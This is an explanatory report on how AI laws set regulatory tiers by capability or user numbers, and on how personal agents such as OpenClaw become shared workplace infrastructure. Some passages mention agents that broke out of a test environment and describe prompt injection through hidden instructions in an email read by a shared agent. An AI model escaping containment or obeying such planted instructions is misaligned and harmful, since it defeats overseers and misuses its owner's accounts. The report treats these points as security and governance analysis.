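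The DFSA paper also describes how sensible precautions can cause harm when many banks take them at once. If one bank suspects that its AI agent has been hacked and switches it off, its customers wait longer on the phone. But if 30 banks do the same within an hour, payments across a country could stall, even though each bank followed its emergency plan correctly. No bank can see this risk from its own records, so a regulator would have to combine the registers and rehearse the shutdown with all 30.

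## How the EU AI Act and other AI laws set their tiers

Under the EU AI Act, an AI agent generally can't move into a stricter tier just by gaining users, the way a British water company can by gaining customers. The Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and the general-purpose models inside them by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a short guide to the law. User numbers play a small part in both classifications.

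Most agents involve both a model and a system. The model is the trained network that reads requests and proposes actions, while the system is everything the customer gets, including the interface and the tools. For example, a hospital region's booking agent is a system, and the company that sells it may have licensed the model from another developer.

### Sorting systems by use

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, describes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices, such as social scoring. High-risk systems need extensive safety work. Chatbots mainly have to disclose that they are AI, and image generators that their output is AI-generated. The Act places no duties on other systems. The Commission's answers to common questions cite an early estimate that 85% of AI systems fall into this last group.

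A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, such as a surgical robot, that needs an outside safety check under other EU laws. It can also qualify because its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The list includes software that filters job applications, whether a bakery uses it to hire one assistant or a recruitment firm uses it to screen a million people.

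Article 6 exempts a system with a listed use if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task such as sorting documents by type. The exemption never covers systems that profile people. A company that relies on the exemption must still document its reasoning and register the system.

Companies that sell high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, check the quality of their data, keep logs and make human oversight possible. Some of these duties vary with the size of the company, but none vary with the number of users. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, made the simplified paperwork for small and medium-sized companies also available to those with fewer than 750 employees. A firm of 30 people can qualify even if it runs an agent for five million users. The amended Act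 still requires small companies to keep "the degree of rigour" needed to comply.

The same amendment clarified that software used only for convenience, automation or efficient service isn't a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A hospital's booking agent could meet this test of how deeply people depend on software, since an outage can delay a cancer scan. But a safety component is high-risk only if it belongs to a regulated product or to the infrastructure in Annex III, which covers road traffic, water, gas, heating, electricity and critical digital infrastructure. A hospital calendar is neither, so an agent that only fills free slots would probably stay out of the high-risk tier, even with 600,000 residents depending on it.

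That could change if the agent did more. Deciding who is entitled to publicly funded care and triaging emergency patients are both listed uses. An agent that ranked patients by medical urgency might also count as a medical device.

### How Article 7 takes numbers into account

The Commission can add uses to Annex III and must review the list every year. Article 7 limits additions to the eight existing areas and requires the new use to be at least as risky as those already listed. When judging the risk, the Commission must consider how widely people use such systems, how severe the harm could be and whether it could affect many people. It must also consider how far people depend on the outcome, particularly if they can't realistically opt out, and how easily someone could reverse a mistake.

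These criteria cover both how many people depend on a system and how much they depend on it. Hospital booking would meet them fairly well. A region's patients can't choose a different booking system, one fault can affect thousands of them, and a missed scan can't always be rescheduled in time. The Commission could plausibly add hospital booking under essential services.

Article 7 applies these criteria to types of use, though, not to individual agents. If the Commission listed hospital booking because agents in large regions could harm many patients, an agent that books for one village clinic would become high-risk too. An agent that gains many users stays in its tier unless the Commission changes the list for everyone. One advantage is that companies know their tier before launch and gain nothing by understating their user numbers.

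### Sorting models by capability

The AI Act sets two tiers for general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, every developer must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of models "with systemic risk" must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

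Under *Article 51*, a model enters the upper tier if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold the Commission can change (Taylor Wessing, *Obligations on GPAI providers*). A developer whose model passes the threshold can still argue that the model poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics.

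A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six times the number of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data. A model with 30 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would take

6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 2.7 × 10²⁴

operations, or about a quarter of the threshold. To pass it with the same data, the model would need more than 111 billion parameters. Developers often offer smaller models because they are cheap to run, which also makes them attractive for serving millions of people.

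The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. Annex XIII, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists seven criteria it must consider. Five concern the model itself: its size, training data, training compute, types of input and output, and performance on tests, including its autonomy and the tools it can use. The other two concern reach and cover the number of registered end users, for which the annex sets no minimum, and whether the model has a high impact on the EU market. The Act presumes this impact once the model has been made available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

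Ten thousand businesses is a low threshold, since the EU has more than 30 million and one in 3,000 would be enough. The Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, uses the same figure but also requires 45 million monthly end users. In Annex XIII, reaching the threshold meets only one of the seven criteria and doesn't automatically place a model in the upper tier.

The annex's measure is also crude. It counts a hairdresser with one account the same as a hospital group, and it includes every business with access, even those that don't rely on it.

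### Whether reach is enough

Suppose the 30-billion-parameter model has 100 million users in the EU but is clearly weaker than the best models. It is unclear whether the Commission could put it in the upper tier, because different parts of the Act support different answers.

Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must also be able to spread widely and have a significant effect on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to things like public health and safety. Read literally, the definition always requires high-impact capabilities, while reach is only one of two ways to meet the market-effect condition. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that at least match the most advanced models, so a weaker model doesn't qualify however many people use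 it.

The Act's preamble gives more weight to a model's reach. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 111*, a model should count as posing systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". However, the same sentence starts from the premise that systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities. Recitals also aren't binding, so a court can use one to interpret an unclear article but not to override a clear one.

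Article 51, which is binding, allows the Commission to designate a model with "capabilities or an impact equivalent to" those of the most capable models. The wording is awkward because the clause it refers back to mentions only capabilities, with no impact to compare against. The most natural interpretation is that a model qualifies on impact if it affects the EU about as much as a highly capable one would, because the words "or an impact" would add almost nothing if capability were always required.

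Someone who favors the stricter reading could answer that user numbers still have a purpose. Capability tests are imprecise, so a large number of users could tip the decision for a model close to the frontier.

Article 51 and Annex XIII seem to give the Commission a reasonable case for designating a model because of its reach. But even after designation, the developer of a weak model could reasonably argue that the extra duties leave it nothing to do. They require it to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the definition of those risks still refers to high-impact capabilities. The Commission's position would be much stronger with a popular model that is only slightly less capable than the best.

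If the strict reading is right, the developer of the model with 100 million users has the same duties on documentation, copyright policy and training summaries as a developer with 500 users. Companies that build high-risk systems on the model would still have to make those systems safe, but nobody would be required to examine what happens if a fault in the model affects all 100 million people at once.

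By contrast, a lone researcher running the strongest model in existence would have no duties as a model developer until release, because the Act's definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

### The Code of Practice and designations so far

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet their duties. Its safety chapter, which is for models already in the upper tier, lists the number of business users and end users among the factors that can raise a systemic risk. This count includes people who use the model through another company's product, so it is broader than the number of registered users, but it leaves out patients and customers who never use the product themselves.

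The code contains no user threshold. A developer whose model has 200 million users should consider that number when estimating risks and choosing safeguards, but largely decides how much difference it makes. The code leans toward the strict reading of the law, since it treats a link to high-impact capabilities as an essential feature of a systemic risk and dependence on reach as only a contributing one.

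Following the code is voluntary. The European Parliament notes that, unlike official standards, the code doesn't give those who follow it a presumption of compliance. By October 2026, the Commission hadn't requested any standards for general-purpose models.

As of early December 2026, the European Commission appears not to have designated any model because of its reach. Article 52 of the AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, leaving out confidential business information, so any such designation should eventually become public. A developer can ask for reassessment after six months if it has new and detailed reasons, which might include a large fall in users.

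So far, the question has mattered little in practice because the most popular models have tended to be among the most capable. It would matter more if most agents came to run on cheap models well below the threshold.

### What applies in December 2026

The 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Date | What starts to apply |
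|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | The first eight bans |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | Most transparency duties, and enforcement against model developers |
| December 2, 2026 | A ban on systems that make sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by older systems |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III (originally August 2, 2026) |
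| August 2, 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products (originally August 2, 2027) |

As of October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems was finished, on quality management.

The rules for models are further along. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). After OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

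The Act has no separate tier for agents. The European Commission considers the definitions of systems and models broad enough to cover them, but calls its views on agents preliminary. It also says a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive when it considers designating a model. The 2026 amendment mentions agentic AI in a new list of codes for the kinds of technology an outside assessor is qualified to check, but these codes don't affect an agent's tier.

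The postponed dates also create a gap in the rules for agents that grow quickly. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly. According to the European Union, selling a single unit before the deadline exempts later units of the same type and model. A company that sells an agent for screening job applicants to one employer in November 2027 could therefore sell the same agent to 50,000 employers over the next few years without meeting the high-risk rules. Systems meant for public authorities lose the exemption in August 2030.

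Few agents will stay the same for that long. A new model or set of tools could easily count as a significant change in design, while a 50,000-fold increase in customers does not.

### A scheduling agent with 1, 10,000 or 50 million users

Suppose a startup sells a scheduling agent in the EU, and the agent runs on another company's model. The agent reads its users' calendars, proposes meeting times and writes to the other people involved.

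| | 1 user | 10,000 users | 50 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| It arranges meetings | Transparency duties | Transparency duties | Transparency duties |
| It also chooses which job applicants get interviews | High-risk from December 2027 | High-risk from December 2027 | High-risk from December 2027 |
| Tier of the underlying model | Unchanged | Unchanged, but possible evidence of reach | Unchanged, but stronger evidence of reach |
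| Who supervises the agent | A national authority | A national authority | A national authority, or the AI Office if the agent counts as a very large platform or search engine |

The transparency duties are light. The agent must be designed so that the people it deals with, including a dentist's receptionist who gets its email, know it is an AI. The Act would require nothing more at 50 million users, even though an error in the agent's handling of summer time could then make several million people miss appointments in the same week.

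Adding one feature has a much larger effect. If the startup lets employers use the agent to choose which applicants to interview, the agent moves into the high-risk tier even if only one employer uses it.

The second column is relevant to reach only if the 10,000 users are businesses. Even then, they registered with the startup, not with the model's developer, and Annex XIII doesn't specify whether the model's business users are these businesses or the startup. Measuring reach through API accounts has the same problem of hidden users.

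The last row contains the Act's only fixed link between a system's number of users and its treatment. Since the 2026 amendment, the AI Office alone supervises AI systems that are, or are built into, a very large platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act. The European Union justifies this by citing the reach of these services and their potential for "complex and large societal harms". The amendment changed who enforces the AI Act for these systems but did not change their tier. If the startup had developed the model itself, the AI Office would generally have supervised the agent from its first user.

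### Laws with user thresholds

The Digital Services Act (DSA) has a tier for services with at least 45 million monthly users. ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot in this tier, according to *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026). OpenAI must now assess and reduce the service's risks, such as those to elections, minors and mental health. It must also undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to data, as Vermeulen and Lemoine explain.

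The tier was written for services that spread information, so it fits agents poorly. A scheduling agent that keeps each user's calendar private is probably not a platform, even with 50 million users. If it also searches the web, its search function might qualify, as ChatGPT's did. Vermeulen and Lemoine consider it unsettled whether the DSA's strictest duties also cover ChatGPT's chat function, but they see a case for it because OpenAI must examine systems related to its search service.

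The process is also slow compared with the growth of AI products. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* that OpenAI's user figure covered the six months to March 2026. The European Commission gives OpenAI until January 2027 to comply, about nine months after that period ended.

China has proposed much lower thresholds for AI services that imitate a human personality and form an emotional connection with users, such as AI companions. Under draft rules the Cyberspace Administration of China released in December 2025, a service would need a security assessment once it had a million registered users or 100,000 monthly ones. Services of any size would also need one when they launched or made a major technical change. The assessment would cover the number of users, their ages, how long they spent with the service, and how the company recognizes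 and helps those at serious risk. This comes closer to measuring how deeply users depend on a service than the DSA does, although the draft addressed emotional reliance rather than the consequences of an agent's mistakes, such as booking the wrong day.

California's AI Transparency Act applies to companies whose generative AI system is available in the state and has more than a million monthly visitors or users anywhere. These companies must offer a free tool for checking whether their system made an image, video or recording, and they must put hidden marks in such content. Legislators moved the starting date from January to August 2, 2026, and added duties for online platforms with more than two million monthly users, starting in 2027. The law would require almost nothing of a company whose scheduling agent produces only text, even if the agent had 50 million users.

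| Rule | Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Annex XIII | 10,000 registered business users in the EU | Presumption of high market impact, one factor in designating a model |
| China's draft on humanlike AI | 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users | Security assessment |
| California's AI Transparency Act | More than 1 million monthly visitors or users | Detection tool and marks in images, video and audio |
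| DSA | 45 million average monthly users in the EU | Risk assessment, audits and access for researchers |

China's threshold of 100,000 monthly users is about one in 14,000 of its people, while the DSA's is one in ten people in the EU. The gap is partly due to the cost of complying, since the yearly audits the DSA requires would ruin many services with 100,000 users.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act sets its tiers by capability and company size instead. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it places the most duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. Revenue is a rough sign of how many people use a company's products, but a free model could have hundreds of millions of users and earn very little.

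None of these laws would put the medical supply company's agent in a higher tier, because their thresholds apply to the number of direct users, which is 41, and not to the 12,000 customers.

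## How an agent built for one person becomes shared infrastructure

The user thresholds in these laws suit companies that sell a service and can see it growing. An agent can also become important inside one workplace, where nobody sells it and the person who built it only wanted help with a chore.

### From a chore to a service

Suppose a hospital pharmacist sets up an agent on her own laptop. Every morning it reads emails from suppliers and sends her a list of drugs that are running low. If the list looks wrong, she checks the shelves. Light safeguards are reasonable because she is the only person who gives the agent instructions, she reads everything it produces, and she could switch it off and lose only a few minutes a day.

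Then she adds the agent to the pharmacy's group chat so that 12 colleagues can message it. The agent no longer serves just one trusted user. Her colleagues may be honest, but they want different things from it. One asks it to stop mentioning a drug that his ward never uses, and the drug disappears from everyone's list. The agent can still read the pharmacist's mailbox, so anyone in the chat can ask it what her emails say.

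A few months later, a technician writes a short program that reads the list at 7 a.m. and orders whatever is on it. Until then, a pharmacist saw each mistake before it had any effect, but now the order goes out before anyone checks the list.

After the list has been right for a year, the hospital stops its weekly stock count. That makes the agent hard to switch off, because the count was the hospital's other way of finding out what was running low. Patients who have never heard of the agent now depend on it for their medicine.

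Finally, the pharmacist takes a job elsewhere. The agent keeps running under her accounts, and nobody else has its passwords or knows why it ignores certain suppliers. It may stop when the IT department closes her email account, a routine task for someone who doesn't know the agent exists.

These steps can come in a different order, and many agents never get past the group chat. Only adding the colleagues changes the agent's settings. The ordering program, the canceled stock count and the pharmacist's new job are all changes outside the agent, so its logs would contain little or nothing unusual. A rule that imposes stricter duties as more people depend on an agent would need triggers for those events too.

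### Hyrum's law

Each new dependent also makes the agent harder to change. Hyrum Wright, a software engineer at Google, observed what programmers call Hyrum's law: once an interface has enough users, somebody will rely on each of its observable behaviors, even undocumented ones. For example, the technician's program may look for the word "none" in the pharmacist's list on a quiet day, even though she never promised it would be there. If the agent writes "nothing to report" instead, the program might try to order a drug by that name.

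A small calculation shows how quickly this happens. If each dependent has a chance q of relying on a particular quirk, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of N dependents relies on it is

1 − (1 − q)^N

If each dependent independently has a one in 1,000 chance of relying on a particular quirk of the agent, the chance that at least one of them does is about 10% with 100 dependents, 63% with 1,000 and over 99.9% with 10,000. If the agent has 50 such quirks and 1,000 dependents, somebody relies on about 32 of the quirks, and the owner probably can't name any of them.

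People cope with small changes better than programs do. A pharmacist who reads "nothing to report" knows what it means. Another AI agent reading the list will probably interpret the phrase correctly too, but it might misinterpret a subtler change without producing a visible error.

### OpenClaw's first year

The personal agent OpenClaw went through similar changes in public, and much faster. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a study that classifies AI agents, traces its history. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 as a weekend project called Clawdbot. It ran on a Mac, took instructions through WhatsApp and carried them out with shell commands. It supported only one user.

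After Anthropic raised trademark concerns, Steinberger renamed the project Moltbot on January 27, 2026, and OpenClaw two days later. It had gained 60,000 GitHub stars by February 2, and on March 3 it reached 250,829 and became the most-starred software project on the site. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had more than 370,000 by August.

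People were using OpenClaw to clear their inboxes, book restaurants and check in for flights, according to *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (Mijares Torres, 2026). One user said the agent had sent hundreds of unwanted messages after gaining access to iMessage, so a personal agent was already bothering people who had never installed it.

The project still had safeguards suited to a hobby. Anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish an add-on in its marketplace, and in February a security firm found malicious code in 341 of 2,857 add-ons. The same month, Steinberger announced on his website, steipete.me, that he was joining OpenAI and setting up a foundation for what he called his "playground project".

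In late April, a series of updates slowed many installations and left some stuck repairing themselves. OpenClaw (2026) apologized in May, and Steinberger acknowledged that people now ran the software "as actual infrastructure". He also called the project "still too founder-driven" because too much of the release, review and support work fell to him. The pharmacy had the same weakness, though far fewer people relied on its agent.

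The foundation opened in July as an American nonprofit, and OpenClaw named ten people on its first full-time staff. The foundation makes it less likely that the software will be abandoned if Steinberger loses interest, but it doesn't help a hospital whose pharmacist built an agent with that software and then left.

The foundation also reported 4.5 million new "claws", or agents, every week, which is hard to reconcile with the three million monthly users that Li and colleagues give for late April. If both figures are right, either use grew enormously in three months or people abandon most new agents soon after creating them. We can't tell which from the star counts, since they don't measure use.

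At the end of August, OpenClaw 2.0 added shared sessions, roles for different users and approval controls. Franzen (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding*, describes a shift from a personal agent toward something an organization could provide to its employees. An enterprise edition, which OpenAI had started and then donated to the foundation, followed a month later. Lin (2026), in *OpenClaw Enterprise*, presents it as ready for internal pilots, with a full release due later in the year.

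Lin also quotes an engineer at OpenAI whose team shares an agent called Androidclaw. When an alert reports a broken build (a version of the software that fails to compile), Androidclaw finds the change responsible and can quickly repair the build, sometimes by writing a fix and merging it into the team's code. The engineers could presumably still repair builds themselves, so the agent isn't yet hard to switch off. That may change in a few years if the team includes people who have never had to trace a broken build.

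### Changes in the security guide

OpenClaw's developers publish a guide to who can safely share a gateway, the program that connects agents to messaging apps and controls the agents' tools. They revised the guide several times in 2026.

| | Who could share one gateway | Advice for groups that don't trust each other |
|---|---|---|
| May | One trusted operator, though a company team could share an agent used only for business | Run separate gateways |
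| July | One trusted operator | Run a complete copy for each group, with an experimental tool called Fleet |
| September | One operator, or a team whose members trust each other | Run a complete copy for each group |

The change is smaller than it looks, because in May OpenClaw already accepted a shared company agent if it ran on a dedicated machine with its own accounts and its users were in the same circle of trust. By September, OpenClaw listed group chats and multi-user operation as supported uses within such a circle.

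The default settings were still suited to one person, even though OpenClaw now supported teams. According to its September guide, *Security trust model*, an agent could still run commands without asking for approval, which the developers still described as the default for a trusted single operator. Unless someone restricted it, an agent with tools and no sandbox (an enclosure that limits what a program can touch) could also read every conversation on its gateway, including other users'. A team could change both settings, but one that read only that teams were supported, and changed nothing, would get the settings chosen for one person.

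Whether a behavior counts as a bug also depends on the intended user. Between January 10 and April 30, OpenClaw received 1,309 security reports and closed 746 of them as invalid, some because they only described the agent running commands, as it is designed to do. Some of the same behavior should be reassessed once a team shares an agent. For example, letting the owner read all of an agent's old conversations is a feature, but on a shared agent it may also let a new employee read the manager's conversations.

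The developers concluded that settings inside one gateway weren't enough to separate groups that don't trust each other. Fleet gives each group, or tenant, a complete copy of OpenClaw with its own storage, passwords and network. OpenClaw's *Multi-tenant hosting* explains that agents' sandboxes can limit the damage from a bad instruction but can't securely separate tenants who share a gateway. Even with separate copies, every tenant must still trust whoever runs the host machine.

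Fleet separates the tenants' data, but one failure can still affect every tenant. All the copies stop if the host machine stops. They also run the same official software, so an update like those in April could break them all. An operator can reduce the risk from updates by upgrading one tenant first and waiting a few days before upgrading the rest.

The computing center of the United Nations University (UNU) also kept users apart by giving each one a separate copy of OpenClaw, without changing its code. UNU's *Multi-User OpenClaw* (2026) describes a system with 300 to 400 registered users, each with an isolated workspace, and 93 automated tests that check the isolation. Computing costs less than $450 a month, or at most $1.50 per registered user, because idle workspaces shut down. That excludes the work of building the system.

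Isolation deals with only one of the pharmacy's problems, the loss of a single trusted user. In one of UNU's examples, a user's agent gathers AI news every morning and posts a summary to a team's Slack channel. The workspace is fully isolated, but the whole team may come to rely on the summary, and the user may not be watching when the agent posts it. If the summary were a list of drugs to order, the isolation tests would pass even if the list was wrong.

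### One set of permissions for everyone

A hospital's records system checks who is logged in before it opens a patient's chart. A shared agent can bypass that check. When a colleague types a request, the agent chooses a tool, and the tool checks the agent's login rather than the colleague's permissions. That login often belongs to the agent's owner. If the owner is a pharmacist, a porter who isn't allowed to open charts could ask the agent to open one, and the records system would receive only a request from the pharmacist's account.

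OpenClaw's developers warn in their guide that everyone who can message an agent shares its "delegated tool authority". The gateway uses the number that labels each conversation to route replies, but that number doesn't limit what the person in the conversation may do. Newer versions have roles that restrict what each teammate's connection can do, but the developers describe them as aids to collaboration and don't rely on them to separate users who distrust each other.

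The model might refuse the porter's request, but nobody should count on it. A cleverly worded request may get through, and the agent also reads text from outsiders. If a colleague asks it to summarize a supplier's email, instructions hidden in that email could influence what it then does with the pharmacist's accounts. The September guide therefore advises owners to decide first who can reach the agent and what it can access, and to assume that somebody will manipulate the model.

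Letting an agent run commands without approval makes sense when it has one owner. She gives the instructions and bears the consequences, so with an approval prompt she would mostly be confirming what she had just requested. In a workplace, the person who gives an instruction often isn't the one it harms. If a technician tells the agent to delete old files, the pharmacist may lose records she needs for an inspection. An approval prompt would help only if it went to the pharmacist, since the technician would approve the request anyway.

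Approval prompts also lose their value when people tire of them. Li and colleagues cite a Microsoft assessment that found most OpenClaw users had chosen to approve whole types of action automatically. Ma and colleagues studied 73,093 Reddit posts by people describing their own use of OpenClaw, using a language model to label which human value each post concerned, such as affordability or control, and whether the agent had met it. Users' values were mostly met in posts about what the agent delivered and mostly unmet in posts about supervising it. Reddit users aren't a representative sample, and people with complaints may post more. Still, if many owners struggle to supervise an agent they use alone, a busy team probably won't supervise a shared one better.

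In February, 20 researchers reported serious failures after attacking six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. Steinberger objected that they had turned off protections and then presented the results as what ordinary users get. He argued that OpenClaw is built for one trusted person per agent, and that untrusted people who share an agent get its access by design. He has a point about the framing, although by May, at least, running commands without approval was the normal setting. But the design doesn't stop an owner from adding 12 colleagues to a chat, and few of them will have read the guide.

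### Figures for exposed copies

The most commonly cited figures count copies of OpenClaw that strangers can reach over the internet, which is a poor substitute for knowing how many personal agents have ended up with other users. UNU gives 135,000 for early 2026 but doesn't name a source. Li and colleagues give more than 500,000 for late March, of which over 30,000 had material security risks and over 15,000 were open to known attacks. They took these numbers from other reports and don't explain the counting method.

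Even an exact count of reachable copies would not measure how many people use each one. A reachable copy could be a forgotten test with no users, or a well-protected agent that serves one person who travels. The pharmacist's agent might never appear in such a scan, even though her colleagues use it, because they reach it through a chat app. The scans show only that outsiders can connect, though Li and colleagues treat this exposure as evidence that a personal tool now runs in a "multi-user" world.

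### An 11-line package and a full spreadsheet

Small tools became shared infrastructure long before AI agents. The package left-pad was 11 lines of JavaScript that added characters to the start of a piece of text, for instance to turn 7 into 007. Many other packages broke when its author, Azer Koçulu, removed it from npm on March 22, 2016, along with more than 250 others he had written. He was angry that npm had given the name of one of them, kik, to a messaging company.

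npm soon recorded hundreds of failed installations per minute. Another programmer published an identical replacement within about ten minutes, but many installations still failed because they asked for the old version number, 0.0.3. This was Hyrum's law at work, since even the version number had become something that others relied on. npm restored the original after about two and a half hours and later made it much harder to remove a package that others use.

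The second case did more harm. In 2020, Public Health England collected positive COVID-19 tests from laboratories and loaded them into spreadsheets in an old Excel format that holds only 65,536 rows. Each result took up several rows, so a file had room for about 1,400 cases. When infections rose that autumn, the results that didn't fit were left out, and 15,841 cases went missing from the daily figures between September 25 and October 2.

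The people who tested positive still got their results, but contact tracers received the missing cases late. If each person had three close contacts, about 48,000 people were warned too late. The economists Thiemo Fetzer and Thomas Graeber estimated that the delay led to roughly 125,000 more infections and 1,500 more deaths.

Both tools were simple and had changed little before they failed. Koçulu hadn't planned for millions of downloads a month, and whoever chose the spreadsheet format probably didn't expect so many cases. The people who suffered hadn't chosen the tools and mostly didn't know they existed.

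The two failures differed in how quickly people noticed them. left-pad's absence caused error messages at once, and npm fixed the problem the same afternoon, but the spreadsheet kept producing plausible totals for about a week. The pharmacist's former colleagues would probably notice the same morning if her agent crashed, but if it left one drug off the list, they might not find out until a patient needed that drug.

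### What an agent adds

An agent has authority that these tools lacked. left-pad could only return text to the program that called it. The spreadsheet could lose a case, but it couldn't email the patient or order a test. The pharmacist's agent can send email and, through the technician's program, spend money. Its mistakes can therefore lead to emails or purchases, some of which are hard to reverse.

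The agent also has a memory that can carry one person's influence to another, unlike left-pad, which treated every call the same way whatever earlier callers had asked for. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* that errors, private information and planted instructions can persist in an agent's stored state and affect later users. The risk is greater when several people share one copy of the agent. In the pharmacy, a single request to ignore a drug could still affect the list years later, when no one remembers who made it.

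The model under the agent can change as well. Version 0.0.3 of left-pad still does what it did in 2016, but an agent that rents its model from a company must switch when the company retires that model. The new model may word or order things differently, or refuse requests that the old one accepted. In the earlier example, dependents relied on about 32 of the agent's 50 quirks. If a new model changes a fifth of the quirks, about six of those 32 will break at once, and nobody has a list of them.

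An owner can avoid this by running an open-weight model on local hardware and never updating it, but this preserves the model's faults along with its quirks. The pharmacy might be safer switching models on a planned date, with both versions writing the list for a month so somebody can compare them.

### Most personal agents may never spread

The pharmacy's agent went through every step, but most agents probably won't. Many will only sort one person's email until that person loses interest. Lin acknowledges that organizations have made only limited use of agents that run continuously, and that most IT departments ban platforms like OpenClaw by default. Franzen notes that public interest had cooled considerably since March.

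Safeguards for the few agents that spread to many users can burden everyone else. Steinberger wrote that making OpenClaw safer had taken some features away from ordinary users, even those whose single-machine setups had been fine. "Most of the hardening targets multi-user threats most users never hit", he wrote, but the users who did face those threats were by then running the software in production.

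Suppose a rule required two hours of work, worth $100, from each of three million owners. The total cost would be $300 million. If one agent in 1,000 spreads, the rule is meant for only 3,000 agents and costs $100,000 for each of them. At the earlier price of $15,000 a month, that would pay for more than six months of engineering work on each one. Nobody has measured what share of agents spreads, but it would have to be much higher than one in 1,000 to justify the cost of the rule.

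The few agents that spread could still cause much of the harm. If those 3,000 agents had 1,000 dependents each, they would affect three million people, as many as there are owners. A safeguard that takes one minute instead of two hours would cost about $2.5 million in total, or $830 for each agent that spreads. Similar reasoning supports requiring two-factor login from everyone who publishes a software package.

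Letting hobbyists go first also has some value. Goldman (2026), in *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents*, quotes Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, who expected people to learn a great deal from hobbyists "before anybody tries it at an enterprise level". Heavy rules in November 2025 might have prevented that learning. But the head start was short. Within about three months of Goldman's February 12 article, Steinberger was writing that companies ran OpenClaw in production.

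Banning agents at work may not much delay the point when colleagues depend on one, because an employee can run an agent on a personal laptop and paste its output into a shared document. Colleagues may come to rely on that document without knowing that an agent writes it, and the IT department will have no record of the agent.

Some precautions take so little work that they are worthwhile even for a personal agent that will probably stay personal. The pharmacist could have spent about ten minutes on the first day giving her agent its own email address and forwarding suppliers' messages to it. Her colleagues could then have asked the agent about those messages without gaining access to the rest of her mailbox. If the messages had been forwarded from a shared pharmacy address, the agent would also have kept receiving them after the hospital closed her account.

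## Raising safeguards as dependence grows

Once the hospital stopped counting its stock, ten minutes of precautions would not have been enough for the pharmacist's agent. Somebody had to notice that patients now depended on it and move it to a stricter tier. Operators of gas pipelines and water systems in the United States routinely deal with this kind of reclassification because towns keep growing after the pipes are laid.

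### Houses near a gas pipeline

A suburb can grow up around a pipeline that was laid through farmland, so US rules classify each stretch of pipe by the buildings around it. For every continuous mile of pipe, the operator counts the occupied buildings within 220 yards on either side, counting each apartment separately. *Class locations*, in the US government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), defines the classes.

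| Class | Surroundings | Share of the steel's strength a new pipe may use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 10 buildings | 72% |
| 2 | 11 to 45 buildings | 60% |
| 3 | 46 or more buildings, or a place within 100 yards where at least 20 people regularly gather | 50% |
| 4 | Mainly buildings with four or more stories | 40% |

The percentages date from an industry standard of 1955. Leaving aside corrections for welds and temperature, they limit the pressure P through the formula

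P = 2StF/D

where S is the strength of the steel, t is the thickness of the pipe's wall, D is its diameter and F is the percentage for the class. A pipe that may carry gas at 1,000 pounds per square inch (psi) in Class 1 could therefore carry only 694 psi if an operator built it in Class 3.

Suppose a developer builds 50 houses beside that pipe. The operator must study the change, including the pipe's condition and history and any barriers to further growth of the neighborhood, according to FindLaw's *Change in class location*. It has 24 months from the change to bring the pipe into compliance. eCFR's *Change in class location*, current as of August 2026, allows several ways to do so.

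| What the operator does | Highest pressure afterwards |
|---|---|
| Lowers the pressure to the limit for a new Class 3 pipe | 694 psi |
| Shows that the pipe has withstood 1,250 psi for at least eight hours | 833 psi |
| Installs thicker or stronger pipe | 1,000 psi |
| Keeps the pipe and inspects it much more closely | 1,000 psi |

The inspection option took effect in March 2026 and covers only certain Class 3 pipes. The operator must test the pipe to 1.25 times its maximum pressure and have valves on both sides that can shut off a rupture. The operator must also patrol the route monthly, check for leaks four times a year and repeat the study of the pipe's surroundings every year. If the pipe leaks or ruptures, the operator has 24 months to switch to one of the older options.

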